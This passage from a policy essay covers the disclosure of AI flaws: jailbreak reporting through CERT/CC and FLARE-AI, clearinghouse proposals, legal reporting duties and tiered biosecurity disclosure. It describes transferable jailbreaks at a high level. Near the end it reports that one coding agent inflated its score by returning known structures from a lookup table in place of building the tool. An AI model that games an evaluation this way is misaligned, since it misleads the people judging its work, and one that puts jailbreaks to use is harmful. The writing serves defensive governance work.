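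According to METR, Anthropic said it withheld the evidence to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. That aim is sensible, and a safety group might share it, since people worry about AI development accelerating. But outsiders cannot verify the explanation, so the public has to trust METR's conclusions and Anthropic's claim that the evidence needed to be hidden.

METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This matters because readers can then discount a conclusion whose support they cannot see. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty have no such right, so outsiders cannot tell when anything is missing.

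### Limits on what employees publish

Employees who find flaws in their own company's models need its permission to publish. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, citing seven current and former research scientists. The new rules included a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic. One employee told the newspaper that the lab had blocked research that compared Google's Gemini model unfavourably with its rivals. The same person said the lab had also blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it feared the paper would look like retaliation.

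Someone close to the company disputed part of this, telling the Financial Times that it does not block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time for a fix. The allegations come from unnamed people and are hard to check. Delaying a paper to protect a commercial secret is also different from hiding a flaw, and most of the reported rules seem to concern secrets. Simple self-protection does not explain the case of the ChatGPT paper either, since Google would have gained from a competitor's embarrassment. The case fits a broader worry that a company's many relationships give it reasons to keep a finding quiet.

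If the account of the Gemini research is right, the case resembles that of an unpublished drug trial. The researchers may have worked honestly and reached a sound result, and the distortion came afterwards, when somebody else decided which papers to publish. Checking the quality of the published papers could not reveal that distortion.

### A proposal for peer review

One response is to require more evidence before a safety claim receives scientific approval. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to set such a standard. It would cover claims that a highly capable model is below a danger threshold, has adequate safeguards or is fit for release. It would apply to a test score only if a paper used the score to support such a claim.

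The present situation has been described as an "evidential inversion". Researchers who report a result on an ordinary image-recognition benchmark are expected to share code and data so that others can repeat the work. A company that says experts found its model gave no dangerous help with biological weapons may publish only a few sentences, without the method or the threshold, even though far more depends on the answer.

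Under the proposal, authors would list every safety claim in a paper, its scope and the materials needed to check it. Each claim would then fall under one of three levels of disclosure:

- Public: the authors release enough for anyone to repeat the test, and the claim gets full weight.
- Controlled: a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the materials, the public gets a summary with reasons for the redactions, and the claim gets strong but qualified weight.
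- Restricted: nobody outside can examine the materials, and the authors may mention the claim only as context. They may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe to release.

The restricted level puts the burden of secrecy on vendors who want it, because they could keep dangerous material to themselves but could not ask readers to treat it as proof. Anthropic's announcement that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak would probably fall under this level, because it gave neither the methods nor the number of attempts. METR's assessment of research acceleration is closer to the controlled level, because outsiders saw the evidence and disclosed that Anthropic had removed much of it.

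Reviewers would also check whether authors had chosen the right level of openness, and the confidential panel could insist on more if it thought the material harmless. No one does this for the redactions in METR's reports, where Anthropic decides what to remove. Applying the rule to those reports would move part of the publisher's role from Anthropic to people with no stake in the result.

The standard would not settle every dispute over a safety claim. In April 2026, Anthropic argued that its assessment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, would probably have detected any coherent misalignment. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, questioned how reliable that assessment was. Reviewers who could repeat all of Anthropic's tests might still disagree about what those tests would have missed.

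A conference also has power only over the papers submitted to it. Vishwarupe and colleagues hope that a NeurIPS standard would spread, as its earlier rules on reproducibility and ethics did, and they point out that vendors cite research from the conference in their documents. But most claims that affect a release first appear in system cards, risk reports and company blogs. A vendor that did not want to show its evidence to a panel could publish the same claim on its own website.

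## Independent coordinators, auditors and legal duties to report

A vendor has less control over a finding when the finder can also take it to an outside body, or when the law requires the vendor to report it. CERT/CC has long been such an outside body for software, and it now takes AI cases too.

### One jailbreak, three vendors

Suppose a finder has a jailbreak for a hosted model made by Alder, an invented vendor, and does not know that it also works on models from Birch and Cedar. The finder reports it through VINCE, CERT/CC's web portal. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* has space for the product and version, a technical description with proof that the attack works, the conditions an attacker needs and the tools the finder used. The finder may use a pseudonym, but CERT/CC passes contact details to vendors unless the finder objects. A finder who knew that the jailbreak worked on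 all three models would find the form awkward, because it is set up for reports about a single product, though a report can include several vulnerabilities.

Alder has little reason to try the prompt on its competitors' models, but a coordinator does. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* cites Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs CERT/CC. She points out that people who spot a problem in one model are not looking for the same weakness across all the vendors. When CERT/CC and the institute's AI security response team review a report, they can check other vendors' models for the weakness and contact every vendor affected.

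Suppose Alder blocks the prompt within ten days, Birch replies that jailbreaks are not vulnerabilities, and Cedar never answers. CERT/CC cannot order Birch or Cedar to act, but it can publish a note naming all three, normally after the 45 days set in its disclosure policy, and it can issue a CVE number. Birch might contest the number. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that hostile prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but do not fit the CVE definition. CERT/CC can publish the note whether or not that argument is right.

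CERT/CC handled a case of this kind in spring 2025, when David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak that worked on many companies' models with almost no change in wording. One affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the other affected seven of those eight. According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the centre notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X, the company behind Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five vendors 50 days' notice but X only 17.

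CERT/CC's public note does not show which of the eight affected services were fixed, or when. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, but the note includes only DeepSeek's statement and records that six other vendors sent none. DeepSeek considered the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability". Its official status for one of the jailbreaks is "Not Affected", although the note lists DeepSeek among the affected services. Microsoft's Copilot is on both lists of affected services, but Microsoft has no entry among the vendors.

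Even so, the note disclosed that transferable jailbreaks existed, who had found them and when most of the vendors had learned of them. A participant in OpenAI's or Anthropic's biology bounty could not have published any of that without permission. The note also outlined both techniques. That is defensible for jailbreaks that CERT/CC rated as low in severity on their own, but it would be a bad precedent to follow for a jailbreak that produced instructions for a weapon.

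### What CERT/CC finds difficult

CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* began as a list of problems with internet-connected devices, which the centre studied in 2014 and 2015. The centre later recognised many of the same problems in AI. Analysts can see a model's inputs and outputs, but often cannot observe or interpret what happens in between. Companies also build products around models that other firms trained, and inherit flaws they have no good way to inspect.

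Many new vendors are unprepared for reports from outsiders, and they often react at first as Birch does in the invented case. CERT/CC compares vendors' reactions to the stages of grief, from denial and anger through bargaining to acceptance, and repeats decades-old arguments about disclosure with each new vendor.

The most serious difficulty for a coordinator is that AI developers and researchers have not agreed on what "fixing" a vulnerability means, so two vendors could report the same case as fixed and mean different things. Alder could block the exact prompt in an afternoon and close the case even though a slightly reworded version still worked. CERT/CC would then have to decide whether to end the embargo. It could avoid this dispute by agreeing on a test with the vendors at the outset, for example that a set of reworded prompts the vendors have not seen must all fail.

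### FLARE-AI

AI researchers know less about coordinators such as CERT/CC than software security specialists do, so they report many flaws to only one vendor or to nobody. In July 2026, Longpre and colleagues at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form. Before building it, they compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and take reports only about the company's own products. The other eight, including those of CERT/CC, the US agency CISA and several public databases, take reports about any AI system.

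| Feature | The 12 existing systems | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts anonymous reports | 3 | Yes |
| Has a process for sharing reports with other organisations | 8 | Yes |
| Offers a route to publication | 9 | No |
| Gives guidance on child sexual abuse material | 1 | Yes |
| Required fields | 4 to 20 | 6 |
| Total fields | 7 to 53 | 17 to 30 |

The shortest form in the survey is OpenAI's on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, and the longest is MITRE's. A short form is quicker to complete but may leave out what engineers need. To reproduce a flaw in Claude, engineers need to know the version, the mode and whether the user reached Claude through Anthropic's website or another company's product. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms record whether the finder has published the flaw or intends to, although recipients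 consider this critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

Vendors run some of the eight systems that can share reports, but the count covers documented processes, whether or not they are used. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that vendors use these systems to warn competitors.

Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and the rest included staff of coordinators, incident databases and bounty platforms. Finders wanted a short form but recipients wanted a detailed one, so the form requires only six fields and shows most of the others only when earlier answers make them relevant.

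Child-safety specialists warned that people might spread illegal images by attaching them to a report, so the form now stops such reports and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Academics pointed out that flattery by a chatbot may do little harm to one person but a lot across a society, so the team added separate severity ratings for individual and societal harm. The team also changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original sounded like an admission of wrongdoing by the finder.

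The form has eight steps. It opens with yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers classify the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The Alder jailbreak would be a vulnerability because it could be misused but has not been. The second step covers the affected system and, optionally, the finder's contact details. Later steps cover the harm, the evidence and any plans to publish. In the last step, the finder downloads the report and chooses who should receive it.

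FLARE-AI can send a report to dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators, and it suggests some of them based on the model and the type of flaw. It sends the report in a machine-readable format. Developers get the full technical details, while incident databases get only what is suitable for the public. By default, FLARE-AI stores nothing. The finder in the invented case could therefore send one report to both Alder and CERT/CC, and CERT/CC could discover that Birch and Cedar had the same problem.

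Sending a report to CERT/CC no longer guarantees that CISA will deal with it. FLARE-AI connects to the original VINCE portal, but since 17 November 2026 CISA has required anyone reporting to it to use its own new platform, VINCE-NT. FLARE-AI also does not produce the reports that regulators such as the EU's AI Office require, although some of its recipients can forward information to the authorities.

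The evidence that FLARE-AI works comes from trial sessions before its release, in which security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. The researchers ran into unclear terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option, which the team then fixed. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up the response. The trials are reasonable evidence that experts can complete the form, but not that vendors will act on the result. Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report to xAI received an automated reply, and a much tidier report could have received the same.

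### A panel for disputed findings

Birch's claim that its jailbreak is not a vulnerability would be final in most vendors' programmes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose an independent panel to hear such disputes. They argue that a vendor should not decide alone whether a flaw exists, especially when only the vendor can verify the claim.

Under their proposal, each vendor first publishes a detailed model card, a document describing what the system is for and listing the known problems the vendor does not intend to fix. A flaw is behaviour that breaks the promises in the card. The finder submits examples of the bad output, and the vendor checks them and accepts or rejects the report. The finder can appeal any rejection to the panel. The vendor can answer with confidential data, which the panel may examine without showing them to the finder. If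 the data do not refute the report, the panel recognises the flaw and the vendor must start dealing with it.

This procedure would help most with statistical disputes. Suppose a finder submits 20 prompts that all produced racist answers, and the vendor replies that the finder picked them from 20,000 attempts. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but a panel with access to the vendor's logs could.

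It is less clear how it would work for jailbreaks, because the vendor writes the card. Birch could declare that its model has no protection against jailbreaks and so put them all out of scope. Cattell and colleagues would let the panel extend the scope to common uses that the vendor left out, but asking for weapon instructions is not a common use. Publicity may be the better safeguard, because to exclude jailbreaks a vendor would have to state in its card that it does not promise to stop them, which would be awkward to show customers and regulators.

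Organisers tested a panel of this kind at the DEF CON security conference in 2024. Participants received model cards, submitted statistical evidence and took disputes to independent adjudicators. Longpre and colleagues regard the event as proof that the approach is feasible at scale. However, everyone had agreed to join the contest, and a panel would face a harder test if a vendor expected to lose sales because of a ruling.

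### The clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent organisation for jailbreaks that would combine most of these roles. It would have four functions.

1. Take in reports. It would accept them all year from users and researchers, after checking who they are. Finders would sign a confidentiality agreement, but one that let them describe their work in general terms after a fix.
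2. Grade them. All vendors would contribute to a single severity scale, and outside specialists would check whether dangerous-looking answers were correct.
3. Coordinate the fix. It would notify every affected vendor and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help vendors share defences.
4. Reward, credit and report. Finders would receive a bounty paid for by the vendors and could publish under their own names. The public would get figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

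Under this plan, Birch could still dispute the jailbreak's severity in the Alder case but would no longer grade it, and the published figures would record Cedar's silence as a failure to deliver a fix. The bounty matters too, because Anthropic has warned that a finder with no legitimate, well-paid channel may sell a jailbreak on the black market.

A popular model could have more reported jailbreaks than a weaker one because more people try to break it. The time to fix would be a fairer comparison, especially for jailbreaks that affect several vendors on the same day.

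An earlier paper, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), proposed a clearinghouse through which developers, US agencies and other companies would share early information about model capabilities useful for both attack and defence. They could share a warning even when a model's safeguards were working perfectly, whereas a jailbreak clearinghouse would learn of a dangerous ability only after someone had got past the safeguards.

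### Two existing arrangements

The two bodies closest to this proposal each cover only part of it. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its member companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about vulnerabilities. Members could use it to warn one another about a transferable jailbreak and exchange examples for training their filters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Until they publish this, outsiders cannot tell whether they use it at all. The agreement also excludes non-members such as xAI.

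An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the US Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the National Security Agency and CISA. It is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure, confirm them and get them fixed. According to *Policy Pulse*, Ilona Cohen of the bounty platform HackerOne warned in July that it could become something that "looks like a clearinghouse, but functions like a committee". Cohen argued that AI tools already find flaws faster than anyone can act on them, so a body that only collects information would not relieve the shortage of capacity to act.

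The two arrangements mostly deal with different problems. The Treasury's clearinghouse covers flaws in the software that banks, power companies and others depend on, including flaws that AI finds. A prompt that makes a chatbot explain nerve agents would fit better under the Forum's agreement, but its participants are the vendors themselves. Carnegie Mellon University sees FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as possible links in the federal chain, which might in time allow reports of flaws in AI systems to reach it.

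### Objections to a central body

The most obvious danger of a clearinghouse is that thieves and foreign intelligence services would want its collection of working jailbreaks. FLARE-AI avoids most of this risk by storing nothing, but a body that grades jailbreaks has to see them. It could limit how many a thief could steal by deleting each method after the fix. If it received 200 reports a year and each took 30 days to resolve (invented figures), it would hold about 16 live methods at a time, instead of adding 200 every year. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearinghouse to host shared data for training filters, which conflicts with deletion because it means keeping examples. It would be safer to leave the training data with vendors, which have to protect such material anyway.

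Funding is another weakness. If vendors paid a bounty for each accepted finding, every decision in a finder's favour would cost them money, and they could threaten to leave a body they considered too generous. A central fund might reduce this pressure, since pollution auditors in Gujarat became far more honest under a system that included payment from one. Vendors could pay a fixed contribution in advance, based on their revenue, and have no say in individual awards. A large vendor could still leave altogether, so some public money would help.

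An extra organisation could also slow down the fix. Suppose the clearinghouse spends five days grading the Alder jailbreak before it tells anyone, each of the three vendors then needs ten days to fix it, and each unfixed model is misused at a rate of one unit a day. The total is 45 units. If the finder wrote to all three vendors directly, it would be 30. But a finder who knew only about Alder would leave Birch and Cedar exposed. If those two vendors took 90 days to discover the problem and another ten to fix it, the total would be 210. The clearinghouse can remove most of the delay by forwarding a credible report on the day it arrives and grading it afterwards.

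Longer embargoes also carry the risk that others will independently find the same jailbreak before the embargo ends, as Lang (2026) of the software company Red Hat saw happen with software flaws. If they do, a clearinghouse that waits for its slowest vendor will sometimes be keeping secret a method that attackers already have, so it needs the power to end an embargo early.

Competition law is a smaller problem, but the vendors' lawyers will raise it. Rivals that agree on a common price for jailbreaks, or on when to tell customers about them, could be accused of forming a cartel. A clearinghouse reduces that risk if it sets the dates and awards itself and passes on only technical information. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share data on threats and vulnerabilities with the government and one another. Congress has been extending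 the act for short periods, and in September 2026 *Policy Pulse* gave its new expiry date as 11 December. Legal departments may hesitate to approve a long-term exchange that relies on it.

A clearinghouse could not compel anyone to do anything, and this is the hardest objection to answer. CERT/CC's 2025 note printed a statement from only one of seven vendors, which is a fair indication of what a coordinator can expect. Vendors may even have a legal reason to stay silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a company that documents its model's risks creates a record that others could later use to prove negligence. A clearinghouse would weaken that incentive by keeping a dated record of the report whether or not the vendor replied. Ignoring the report would then look worse in court than answering it, although only a law could require the vendor to answer.

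### Duties imposed by law

Several laws now require AI companies to report certain events or submit to audits, and the largest companies have made a related promise to the White House. Most of these duties apply after harm or an attack, so they are poorly suited to a jailbreak that has harmed nobody.

| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Date | Would it cover a jailbreak that has harmed no one? |
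|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, 14 days for a final report | In force since 11 September 2026 | Only if attackers are already using it and it counts as a vulnerability |
| California's S.B. 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days | Passed in 2025 | Almost certainly not |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Passed in 2025 | Probably not as an incident, though it may affect the regular risk summaries |
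| Illinois's S.B. 315 | A critical safety incident; a yearly audit | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | In force from 1 January 2028 | Probably not as an incident, but an auditor could find it |
| White House commitment | None; companies hire outside auditors | 31 December 2026 | Voluntary | Only if the auditor's brief includes it |

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, including those already on sale in the EU. Manufacturers report to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team. The duty to report does not depend on harm, so a company might have to report a flaw that attackers had used without doing damage. A jailbreak known only to its finder and the vendor would not qualify. According to *Policy Pulse*, ENISA's reporting platform accepted only mandatory reports at launch, so a vendor could not have used it then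 to report such a jailbreak voluntarily.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. "High-risk" is a legal category based largely on a system's purpose, such as screening job applicants, and a general chatbot is not automatically included. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights, so a jailbreak that a finder has only documented does not qualify.

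California's definition of an incident is just as narrow. S.B. 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or its developer loses control of it. An incident without injury counts only if a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Tricking a model into giving forbidden answers does not fit that description.

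New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) notes that New York also requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, usually every three months, and that these must not be materially false or misleading. If Cedar ignored a report of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, then told New York in a summary that its safeguards were sound, the summary could be misleading even if the jailbreak was not a reportable incident. This gives a vendor a reason to read the vulnerability reports it receives, although the public would not see the summary.

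Illinois goes further by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo independent safety audits every year. *Policy Pulse* describes its law as the first in the United States to require this. An auditor who reads a vendor's inbox can find jailbreak reports that the vendor never answered, whether or not anyone was harmed. The audits' value depends largely on what the auditor may see and who chooses the auditor. The audits will not begin before 2028, when today's models will probably be long out of date.

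The promise to the White House is due much sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. The commitment is voluntary, but it includes SpaceX, whose AI business received Barton-Cooper's report.

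If Barton-Cooper sent the same report today, no rule in the table would clearly require the company to tell a regulator about it. An auditor could still help by asking for every jailbreak report from the past year, with the dates of the first human reply and the fix. The company would need to keep those records, and the auditor would need to be free to publish the totals.

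## Tiered disclosure in biosecurity

If xAI changes its filters, Barton-Cooper's jailbreak may stop working the same day, but a published recipe for a dangerous virus keeps working. The human body can't be patched like software, a new vaccine takes months at best, and anyone who saved the recipe still has it. Biologists therefore faced a harder disclosure problem than software engineers did, because waiting to publish until after the fix doesn't help when there may never be a fix.

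The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A recipe that doesn't work is a much smaller hazard than one that does. Dual-use research, such as a study of how a virus spreads, has results that can serve both good and harmful purposes.

### The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between ferrets through the air. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted one paper to the journal Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted the other to Nature. Researchers use ferrets because flu spreads among them much as it does among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections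 since 2003, but most had caught it from birds. The papers suggested that the virus could start to spread between people.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The editors were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them.

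No such system existed. The people with a claim to the details included flu researchers, vaccine makers and the laboratories that watched for outbreaks in countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt. Somebody would have had to check hundreds of applicants in many countries, store the papers and deal with leaks. American policy made this harder. Since 1985 the government had held that federally funded basic research should be unrestricted unless it was classified, and a classified paper could not be shared with a laboratory in Jakarta. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing.

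Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay, largely because nobody could set up a workable way to share the details in time. In late March the advisory board considered revised versions and reversed its advice, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

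The missing system was one reason for the reversal. Another was that the revised papers explained the risks more clearly, and made clear that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. Supporters of publication also argued that laboratories could use the findings to spot dangerous strains in wild and farmed birds. One board member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that the March meeting had leaned towards publication.

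Still, the case is poor evidence against tiers, because nobody tried them. The board had proposed a public summary and a restricted full version, but the restricted version had no one to control access, no rules for who would get it and no legal basis. Redaction would therefore have kept the details from nearly everyone, including the people watching for outbreaks, which left only the choice between publishing and withholding. A tiered system also has to be in place before a finding is made, but the board came in after Fouchier had described the work at a conference in September 2011 and the journals' reviewers had read the papers.

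### Redesigned toxins and DNA screening

A more recent case went better, partly because it involved a safety check that could be fixed. Scientists who design a protein on a computer usually order the DNA that encodes it from a company, and many of these companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, pointed out that a biological threat cannot hurt anyone until someone physically makes it. Patching the check on orders can therefore help prevent harm even though the toxin cannot be patched.

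In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used openly available AI tools to design thousands of variants of the toxin ricin on a computer. Two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the variants through their screening software, which failed to flag them.

Horvitz and Wittmann then had to decide whom to tell. According to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council came to their workshop and advised against distributing the paper. They showed it to a few trusted contacts instead. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN, which makes screening software, joined the project and helped work out a rule for whom else to tell. Anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours could be told because, as Beal explained in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*,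 there was "no point in trying to erect a door" behind people who had already entered. Microsoft's security staff also steered the team towards the emergency-response model that CERT/CC represents in software.

| When | Who learned of the flaw | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Leaders of two DNA companies and a few trusted contacts, some in government | The first results |
| The next ten months or so | Partners across the industry and biosecurity organisations | What they needed to test and patch the software |
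| December 2024 | The public | A preprint on the process and results |
| October 2025 | The public | The peer-reviewed paper, without the hazardous data |
| From October 2025 | Approved researchers | Data and code, according to how dangerous they are |

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) report in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that the patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to function like the natural protein. The wider study covered more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and a small fraction still got past screening, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

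The same team later tested whether the patched software could also recognise short pieces of the redesigned sequences, running about 700,000 pieces from 5,505 sequences through four screening tools (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). Two of the tools reliably detected pieces as short as 50 DNA letters without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. The 2024 US guidelines set the minimum length for screening at 200 letters and recommended that tools handle 50 by October 2026.

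These results are encouraging for short pieces, but they don't show how many whole sequences still escape detection. The team tested only sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged in the original study, which left out the variants that most of the tools had missed. Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, but they cite laboratory work on harmless proteins suggesting that current design tools may not be able to make a protein that both works and evades the patched software.

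### Sharing the data through IBBIS

Publishing everything would have given attackers a set of sequences to try, but withholding it would have stopped other scientists from checking the result. Some of the government agencies and biosecurity organisations the team consulted urged full transparency and others restraint, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

The team arranged for IBBIS to hold the sensitive material. The data and code are sorted into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to technical data and the most critical software. Researchers who want access give their name, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts considers the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material they will receive, which includes a promise not to pass it on. IBBIS can release material more widely if the risk falls, and another trusted organisation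 would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft funded the arrangement with an endowment. The journal Science accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

This arrangement provides most of what the H5N1 papers lacked. It also uses non-disclosure agreements more narrowly than the AI companies' biology bounties do. A researcher who gets data from IBBIS must keep the data private, but anyone can know that the flaw existed, how serious it was and who found it.

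The secrecy also deprives DNA companies of information they would want when choosing screening software. Wittmann and colleagues identify the tools only by number, and the tools' scores at 50 letters ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Publishing the names would also help an attacker choose a supplier, which is a reason to withhold them from the public, but a restricted tier for DNA companies could include them.

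### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

AI companies have drafted disclosure tiers for their own biology tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of a test report into information for the public, for trusted networks and for a few private recipients. Trusted networks include government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers. The document also shows which items can move to another tier depending on what the test finds.

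| Tier | Item | What it covers | Depends on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | What the test set out to learn | No |
| Public | Scientific domain | The field, and perhaps a sub-field such as virology | No |
| Public | High-level methods | The type of test, with a redacted sample question for benchmarks | No |
| Public | Public benchmark methods | Full details | No |
| Public | Participant profile | Participants' expertise in biology and experience with AI | No |
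| Public | Models tested | Names, unless they point to an especially vulnerable model | Yes |
| Public | Task examples | Examples that give away nothing dangerous | Yes |
| Public | Analysis methodology | How the evaluators calculated the results | Yes |
| Public | Key high-level findings | Accuracy, general level of risk and human performance | Yes |
| Public | Public benchmark results | Full results | No |
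| Public | Study limitations | Weak statistics, bias and similar problems | No |
| Trusted networks | Fully specified threat models | Detailed accounts of how someone could cause harm | Yes |
| Trusted networks | In-depth methods | Detailed design, including sensitive datasets | No |
| Trusted networks | Detailed analysis | What the results imply about risk | Yes |
| Trusted networks | Model enhancements | Ways to draw more ability out of the model, such as extra training | Yes |
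| Private | Specific model vulnerabilities | How to exploit a particular model by a particular method | Yes |
| Private | Training data | Data that made the model better at a biology test | No |
| Private | Private datasets | Unpublished material for running tests | No |

A jailbreak such as Barton-Cooper's would be a specific model vulnerability, so it would belong in the most private tier. The developer, the company running the model, the evaluator and national security officials might learn of it. They could share it more widely after a patch or after a set time (the Forum suggests 12 months). That time limit improves on bounty agreements that never expire.

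The scheme helps less with jailbreaks that work on more than one model. Other developers belong to the trusted networks, where they may be told that some model is open to attack, but not which model or by what method, and that isn't enough for a company to fix its own model. The Forum allows private disclosure to anyone "for whom the information is decision relevant", which should include a vendor with the same weakness. But someone has to find out that the other vendor has it, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC should do that.

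The items whose disclosure depends on the result raise a different problem. Under these guidelines, a company would normally name its model and report the findings if the test went well, but could withhold both if the test revealed a serious weakness. Each decision might be sensible, yet the published record would make models look safer than they are, as unpublished trials do for drugs. Attackers could also learn to treat a missing result as a sign of weakness. A company could avoid both problems by announcing every test before running it and publishing a dated entry afterwards, even if the entry said only that the results were restricted.

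The Forum considers a related argument from some experts that companies should be more open when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, because they have less to hide if the claim is true and outsiders need the evidence to check it. The NeurIPS proposal makes a similar argument.

The guidelines also cover attention hazards, which arise when a report draws attention to a possible misuse without explaining how to carry it out. These hazards are the best reason for caution about even a short public notice. That reason is stronger when the danger is unfamiliar than when it is chatbots helping with biological weapons, a risk that AI companies discuss openly and offer prizes for demonstrating.

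### Rebuilding what a developer withholds

Tiered disclosure works only if people can't reconstruct the restricted part from the public part. The UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested this with biological AI tools, which design proteins or other molecules. Some developers describe these tools in papers but keep the code private, to sell access or to prevent misuse.

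In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave four AI coding agents 12 hours on one graphics processor to rebuild selected functions of three tools. The agents had the original type of training data but no internet access. They made three attempts with only the abstract of the tool's paper and three with the full text. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool on one performance measure, with the original's score as 100 per cent.

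| Tool | Is the original code public? | Best score from the abstract | Best score from the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed commercial tool that designs molecules | No | 102% | 101% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which finds sequences for a given protein shape | Yes | 103% | 113% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | Yes | 58% | 60% | $31.24 |

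The RFdiffusion3 row leaves out the attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored up to 105 per cent by returning known structures from a lookup table instead of building the tool. The researchers counted no attempt on RFdiffusion3 as a clear success. This is only weak evidence that complexity protects a tool, because RFdiffusion3's official training code also scored zero when they ran it for 12 hours on the same hardware.

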